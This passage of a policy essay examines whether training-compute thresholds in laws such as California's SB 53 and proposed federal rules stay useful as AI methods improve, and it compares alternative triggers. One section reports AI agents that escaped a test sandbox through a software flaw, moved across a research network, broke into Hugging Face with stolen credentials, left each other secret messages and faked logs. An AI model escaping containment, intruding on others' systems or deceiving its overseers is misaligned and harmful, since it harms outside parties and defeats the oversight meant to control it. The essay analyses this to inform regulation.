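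The developer's estimate was accurate, yet on some tasks the finished model matches one trained with ten times as much compute. A 10^26 rule would not have applied to it. European officials would have received notice because the run was above their lower threshold. But someone using the reported figure to decide which tests to prepare would have expected a much weaker model.

If the developer later decided to add 6 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the model's total training compute would exceed 10^26 FLOP. By then the model would already exist, and the developer's staff might be using it. Counting post-training compute would bring the model under the rule but would not restore the months of warning before pre-training.

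### Whether inference scaling defeats training thresholds

Ord argues that inference scaling threatens the whole approach of regulating models by their training compute. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 when it gets 10,000 times more inference compute. The rule of thumb gives a slightly lower figure, about 6 × 10^26. In the older estimates behind the rule, each tenfold increase in inference compute matches a roughly threefold to tenfold increase in training compute. That would put the result between 10^26 and 10^28, which is at least 100 times the model's actual training compute.

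Nobody could afford that much inference for every task, but a user could reserve it for a few important ones. Developers might also find it hard to count inference toward a threshold, because the total would then depend partly on how people used the model. *Beyond Training* describes an analysis by Pistillo and Villalobos of four ways to get frontier capability below a training threshold. Three build on existing models by fine-tuning, reusing or expanding them. The fourth, extra inference, is the only one that needs no additional training.

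One reply is that later improvements still need a good base. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with language models that played chess. They varied the amounts of pre-training and reinforcement learning, and found that a model's loss after pre-training predicted how well it solved puzzles after reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. As the total compute budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for one small model, which still left most of the compute for pre-training. A model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), which studies a simplified mathematical system, also gives pre-training the largest share.

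The chess models used at most 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP for pre-training, less than a millionth of 10^26, so the exact shares probably do not apply to frontier models. Companies' behaviour is better evidence that a large base model remains valuable. Despite its success with Kimi K2.5, Cursor is training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute.

This reply shows that a planned-compute trigger will still have large runs to catch, but not that every dangerous model will need a run above the threshold. Cursor and Cognition started from Moonshot's base models, so neither had to do the original pre-training. A base model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP may be good enough that later improvements make it much more capable than models trained with 10^26 FLOP used to be.

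Another reply is that regulators can track later gains by testing models repeatedly. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best tools and techniques available, treating the result as a lower bound, and requiring safeguards before a model reaches a worrying level. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a safety margin by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded at least 10% of the time, and a danger threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also watch for risky new uses and restrict them, but it can't do this for copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

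Repeated testing works well for gains that arrive after training, because the model already exists and can be tested. But if the duty to test depends on the same compute threshold, models below it may not be tested at all. Tillman adds that models which keep improving with more compute are much harder to test for dangerous capabilities. A tester who spends only $100 per task learns little about what the model could do with $50,000.

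But a tester who does spend that much may see early what others will soon be able to afford. In an example from Epoch AI, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI system first manages it could cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years, if the fastest price declines continue. Governments would then have a year or two to prepare for misuse by people with little money, but not for misuse by a foreign intelligence service, which could pay the $50,000 at once.

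## What could keep an early trigger useful as its threshold ages?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require the company to report it. This was probably because the law defines a reportable incident narrowly, in which case a different compute threshold would not have helped. The 10^26 threshold is still ageing, as efficient models fall below it and a growing number of ordinary ones exceed it. Moving the threshold in either direction would ease one of these problems and worsen the other. The most durable fix is probably to require the largest developers, identified by revenue or research spending, to report their planned runs at regular intervals, and to keep a compute threshold, which officials can revise, for everyone else.

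### The Hugging Face break-in as a test of SB 53

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking other computers so it could test how well they could hack. The models ran in a closed environment whose only route out was an internal service that fetched software packages. They found and exploited an unknown flaw in that service, then moved from machine to machine in OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. After inferring that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, they broke in, partly with stolen credentials. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face stopped it without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test.

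Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Snow could have meant the compute threshold or the level of harm. A spokesperson for the Office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That explanation concerns the kind of incident, and no state official appears to have argued that the models were too small. But the models' training compute does not seem to be public, so they might also have fallen outside the law because they took no more than 10^26 operations to train.

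Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the four kinds of incident that SB 53 makes reportable. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth does not, but it has three conditions:

- the model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring
- it does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour
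- the incident demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe

They thought each condition was uncertain and the third would be the hardest to meet. KQED's simpler reading is that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This seems too broad, because the exception covers tests designed to get a model to deceive its developer, while OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack inside a closed environment.

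The case for deception has also become stronger since Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. The break-in injured nobody and cost relatively little, but it is hard to see what better evidence of catastrophic risk a state could get before a catastrophe. The Office could have defended either answer on whether there was such a risk. That ambiguity is a serious flaw in a reporting duty, because the company makes the first judgement and has a reason to resolve every doubt in its own favour.

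SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law (LegiScan, *Bill Text*), so even a mandatory report would have gone only to the state. The public would still have depended on what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to disclose.

Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That depends on whether the models met its thresholds, which were also 10^26 for compute, plus $100 million for cost. If they met both, OpenAI would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the models down in place before training began. These probably would not have stopped agents from escaping through a flaw nobody knew about. A duty to report loss of control even when no one is hurt might have helped more, because OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. The state could then have started asking questions about two months before the attack became public.

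### What California's review recommended

On September 18, Governor Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws, with recommendations due by November 16. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) lists four subjects the review had to cover, and the compute threshold is not one of them. The four are outside auditors stationed inside the largest laboratories, independent checks on the documents that companies file, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a definition of critical safety incidents wide enough to include the recent losses of control. The last of these deals directly with the gap that the break-in exposed.

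The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the report's main recommendations, none of which would replace the 10^26 figure. Under them, the state would set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow" and require independent testing through every stage of training, development and deployment. It could order a model shut down immediately in an emergency, and it could cap the use of AI to design more capable AI.

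If the standards really apply to every company, developers remain covered however much algorithms improve, and there is no threshold to become outdated. But the rules must then be light enough for a two-person start-up to follow, or officials need a way to decide which companies have heavier duties. Independent testing during training would be expensive for a small developer and pointless for most small models, so the heavier duties would probably still depend on some measure of size.

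The state also lacks testers. Newsom's order gives officials until May 1, 2027 to publish criteria for the independent organisations that would do the testing, so a training run that starts this winter could finish before the state has certified anyone to examine it.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 and similar laws, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. It regards the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own safeguards and governments checking what they report. On that view, a threshold that misses a capable model is especially damaging, because the state loses the evidence it would need to notice that the threshold was wrong.

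### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic (2026) proposed a different repair in June, in a framework for federal law. It would cover a developer that meets two conditions:

- it develops models that require more than 10^25 FLOP to train
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development

The first condition sets the compute threshold at a tenth of SB 53's and would cover more of Anthropic's own models, most of which stayed under 10^26 in 2026, as McCandlish disclosed. The second is similar to SB 53's revenue test but adds research spending, so it would also cover a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and few customers. Anthropic's earlier *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested a cutoff of around $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending. The company now proposes a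 lower compute threshold than California's and a higher financial threshold than it first suggested.

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30, Sacks criticized the bill's proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The most advanced models take around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times as much, so rules meant for them would also reach developers of much weaker models. Sacks also thought the rules might protect established companies from competition, because large laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could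 Raise Costs* (2026) reports both points.

Sacks is right about the compute figure taken alone. At the prices used earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs between $7 million and $13 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But Anthropic's June framework also has a size test. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes the combined conditions as covering only a small number of developers. A start-up that spends $100 million a year on research could train as many models above 10^25 FLOP as that budget allowed, and the framework would not apply until it increased its research spending tenfold.

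The reply works only for a bill that keeps the size test. 24/7 Wall St. describes the October draft as classifying models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems and mentions no condition on revenue or spending. A bill without such a condition would deserve Sacks's criticism. Even with one, his objection could still partly hold over time, because the dollar figure stays fixed while the industry grows. A company whose $60 million in AI revenue doubles every year passes $500 million in just over three years. By then it is hardly a start-up, but its models may still be far behind the frontier.

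A more serious problem than the draft's threshold going stale is that only Congress could make its rules stricter. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the draft would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, without ever letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Hashim praises the draft's provisions on security and on models that escape containment, but calls its rigidity indefensible for a company that expects AI to advance so quickly. California's threshold can also change only by legislation, but if it goes stale, New York can still adopt a better one. Under a federal law that displaced both states' rules, the whole country would have to wait for Congress to act. Anthropic has promised revisions after what Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Anthropic to revise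 its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* as anger among safety advocates. Its head of federal affairs said the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough".

### More models above the line

The problem Sacks raised grows as developers use more compute, because a fixed threshold then covers more models that are no longer exceptional. The Carnegie Endowment (October 2025) cited outside estimates that only a few models exceeded 10^26. JD Supra, which publishes articles by law firms, reports a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030.

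Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26 FLOP (90% intervals). They also expected the number of new models above each threshold to rise every year.

The arithmetic behind such forecasts is simple. If the largest run uses F FLOP today and grows by a factor of h each year, a fixed threshold T falls as a share of the largest run:

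share after t years = T ÷ (F × h^t).

If F is 10^27, the figure Sacks used, and h is 4, Heim and Koessler's estimate of growth in 2024, a threshold of 10^26 is now a tenth of the largest run. It would be a fortieth next year and a 160th the year after. Companies that could never have competed for the largest run would then be training models well above the threshold.

How much this matters depends on what a law requires for each model. Most of SB 53's duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a company needs only one safety framework however many models it trains. Ten companies with two hundred models between them would need ten frameworks, though they would also have to publish a report for each new model. The EU requires a separate notice for every model. If Kumar and Manning are right, by the end of 2028 the AI Office would have received notice of between three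 and nine models for each of the 36 people in its evaluation unit, unless the Commission raises its threshold or the office hires more evaluators.

The forecasts assume that developers will keep using more compute, but Anthropic's figures for 2026 cast some doubt on that. If other leading developers also rely on better methods, fewer models will cross 10^26 FLOP and more of the capable ones will stay below it. Catching weak models and missing capable ones therefore partly trade off against each other, but a fixed threshold can easily do both. One company might have to report a mediocre model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, while a more efficient rival trains a better one with 9 × 10^25 and doesn't have to report it.

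This makes "keep the threshold up to date" an ambiguous instruction. To keep covering a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, officials would have to divide the threshold each year by g, the factor by which better methods reduce the compute required. To keep covering only runs close to the largest, they would have to multiply it each year by h, the factor by which the largest runs grow. If g is 3 and h is 4, the first policy gives a threshold of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years, and the second gives 1.6 × 10^27, which is 144 times higher. Technical expertise can't settle which policy is correct, because the answer depends on whether lawmakers are worried about a particular danger or about whatever the leading developers do next.

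### Alternatives to a fixed number

A replacement for a fixed compute threshold must still apply before training, because early warning was the reason for using compute in the first place. It must also stay useful for longer than a fixed number of operations does.

| Trigger | Can it apply before training? | What happens over time? |
|---|---|---|
| A compute threshold that officials revise | Yes | It stays current only if they revise it often, and in the right direction |
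| A share of the largest run so far | Yes, if developers know how large that run was | It covers a steady number of models but tolerates ever greater capability |
| Effective compute | Only with an estimate of how good the methods are | It follows better methods as far as anyone can measure them |
| Revenue or research spending | Yes, even before a developer plans a run | Better methods don't affect it, but growing companies cross it |
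| Size of a computing cluster | Yes, even before a developer plans a run | Each cluster can produce more capable models, and more companies can afford one |
| Measured capability | Only as a forecast | It follows the danger itself until models outgrow the tests |

**Revision on a schedule** is the most common answer. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, presents SB 53's yearly review as a safeguard against the law gradually covering too many developers. How well reviews work depends on how often they happen. Suppose reviews are τ years apart, and at each one officials lower the threshold to match better methods exactly. Just before the next review, a developer can stay below the threshold and still reach a capability that required up to g^τ times the threshold at the last review. At a g of 3, yearly reviews allow a threefold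 gap and quarterly reviews a gap of about 1.3 times. At a g of 16, the median rate that Scher found for followers, yearly reviews allow a 16-fold gap and quarterly reviews a twofold one.

California's annual review only produces advice to the legislature, so the time between actual changes to the threshold may be much longer than a year. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, though the Parliament and the Council have months to object. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have narrow powers to refine reporting rules, and the case for such powers is at least as strong for thresholds. Lawmakers could instead write a schedule into the statute, so that the threshold falls by a set factor each year without anyone having to act. But estimates of g, the yearly factor the schedule would need to match, run from 1.6 to 60. Over two years, the threshold would have to fall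 by a factor of 2.6 under the lowest estimate and 3,600 under the highest.

**A threshold relative to the largest run** still works well as the number of ordinary models grows. Kumar and Manning estimated that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A small office could examine that many properly.

Its weakness is that the standard rises with the industry. If the largest run grows from 10^27 to 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP in two years, a run of 10^27 will be exempt. With g at 3, matching that exempt run with today's methods would take 9 × 10^27 FLOP, nine times the size of today's largest run. A developer could then train a model more capable than any that now exists without having to report it. One company could also exempt its rivals by training a far larger model. Because developers mostly keep their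 compute totals secret, a company planning a run could not tell whether the rule applied unless a regulator collected the figures and published a reference number.

**Effective compute** corrects directly for better methods, but regulators and developers would have to agree on the efficiency factor. A year after the base date, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP counts as 8 × 10^25 if g is 1.6, which is under a 10^26 threshold, and as 3 × 10^27 if g is 60, which is 30 times the threshold. A single factor for the whole industry would also be inaccurate for individual companies, because their efficiency varies widely.

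Developers could estimate their own factor before a large run by training small models with the old and new methods and comparing the compute each needs. It would be reasonable to ask for this estimate alongside a notice, but it would be a poor trigger. Small experiments understate the gain from any method that works better at scale, as the Transformer did, and each developer would be estimating for itself the number that determines whether it is regulated.

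**Revenue and research spending** avoid these measurements. Accountants already produce the figures, which are available before any training run and don't fall when algorithms improve. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, extends this approach to other indicators of size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, and more than 500 employees working on AI. It lists 10^26 operations beside them and would let a state commission adjust that number. Capital raised is a useful addition because investors usually pay for a new laboratory's first large run long before customers do.

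A rule could use a company's size to decide who reports, then require those companies to file all their significant training plans every quarter, since size does not reveal when a company will train its next model. The proposed American rule had a similar schedule, but a training run of 10^26 operations or a large computing cluster triggered it. If company size had been the trigger instead, Anthropic would have had to report its 2026 models regardless of how much compute they used. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports because a company has a motive to rush or skip a risk assessment when a report is due only at a product's release or only if the company has done an assessment.

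Triggers based on company size miss small developers. As noted earlier, a capability that cost $350 million at the frontier cost followers about $42 million a year and a half later, and a company could spend that without coming near $1 billion in annual research spending. Size-based triggers therefore work for dangers that appear first at the largest companies, but someone would have to act on the warning before the capability spreads. For other developers, a compute threshold is still better than nothing, and a fairly low one would do little harm if it required only a short notice.

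**Cluster reports**, which the federal order of 2023 also required, are the only trigger that covers capacity for reinforcement learning and long reasoning as well as for pre-training, because a cluster counts however its owner uses it. A data centre is also much harder to hide than a training plan. But cluster thresholds age in the same way as thresholds for training runs. A cluster just below the order's threshold needs about 29 days for 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation, and if methods improve threefold, it can reach the same capability in about ten days. The reports also don't show which model is coming or when. They work best as a check on developers' own notices, because officials who know how many chips a company has can tell if its reported runs are implausibly small.

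### Perplexity as a yardstick

Anthropic's June framework acknowledges that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. Such a threshold might still apply before training if it used perplexity, a measure that developers can forecast fairly well from small trial runs.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is a simple transformation of the loss in the scaling laws:

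perplexity = e^L,

where L is the average loss per token, calculated with natural logarithms. A model with a perplexity of 6 is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among six equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards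 more reinforcement learning.

Unlike a fixed compute threshold, a perplexity threshold would keep up with more efficient training, but it would miss other improvements. If a better architecture reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, the perplexity is the same, so the model would still reach the limit even if its training compute fell below 10^26 operations. But reinforcement learning, agent software and longer reasoning all make a model more useful without necessarily making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a perplexity limit would not register these gains. This leads to Kaplan's third point, that a developer that had reached the limit would spend its next billion dollars on improvements the limit doesn't measure. A rule that counts post-training compute would at least raise that developer's total.

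Gaming is also a bigger worry for a limit than for a benchmark, because a developer trying to stay below a limit wants a bad score, which is far easier to produce than a good one. For example, training a model to hold conversations can make it worse at predicting raw text. Regulators would have to specify which version of the model to measure, at what stage and on what text, and keep the text secret so that nobody could train for it or against it. Even then, they would learn little from perplexity about which dangers to expect. It may be most useful as a second figure in an early notice, so that officials could see when a developer expected an unusually good model from an ordinary amount of compute.

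### Limits on AI that improves itself

California is also considering a limit on a different use of computing power. On December 7, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsors. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would cap the share of computing power that leading laboratories may devote to recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to build more capable ones. Becker said it would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest but did not name them. Each month, they would have to publish a report on how they split their computing power between safety work and advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the reports.

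Training thresholds mostly leave this activity out. The EU's total excludes experiments that help only by teaching the staff something, however much compute they use. The bill would let officials follow the research that makes the next model more efficient, which could give them some idea of what to expect before anyone plans a training run.

A cap on a share of computing power has the opposite fault to a cap on a total, because it allows more computing as a laboratory grows. Suppose a laboratory has 10^28 FLOP a year and may use 10% of it, or 10^27, on self-improvement. If its computing power grows 2.6-fold in a year, as the world's total recently did, the same 10% allows 2.6 × 10^27. To hold the amount steady, officials would have to cut the share to 3.8% over the year, or by about a fifth each quarter. The bill allows for this by having the Office of Emergency Services review the caps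 quarterly, which is much faster than any existing procedure for changing a compute threshold. But that office mainly deals with fires and earthquakes, and each review would require a difficult technical judgement.

Measuring the share may be harder than adjusting it. When an engineer uses a coding model to speed up both a commercial product and the training software for the next model, someone has to decide how much of the compute counts as self-improvement. The laboratory would make the first estimate, and it would have a strong incentive to classify the work as product development.

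Laboratories would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others, and the Office would adjust this period quarterly too. The wait is in some ways the more promising idea, because it starts once the model exists and so does not depend on a forecast. It also gives officials the same amount of time whether the model took 10^25 FLOP or 10^27. In the earlier invented example, a model ready on June 15 could not help train its successor until July 15 under a 30-day wait, which is enough time for the 20 business days of testing that the EU's code recommends. The wait would not prevent theft during training, or an escape during a test like the one in July.

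Slower self-improvement would also keep fixed thresholds useful for longer. If AI research by AI systems raised g from 3 to 10, a capability that first takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP would fall below 10^26 after eight months instead of a year and a half. Nobody knows how much a given cap would slow the rate, and developers outside the five laboratories, or outside California's reach, could keep improving their methods without a cap.
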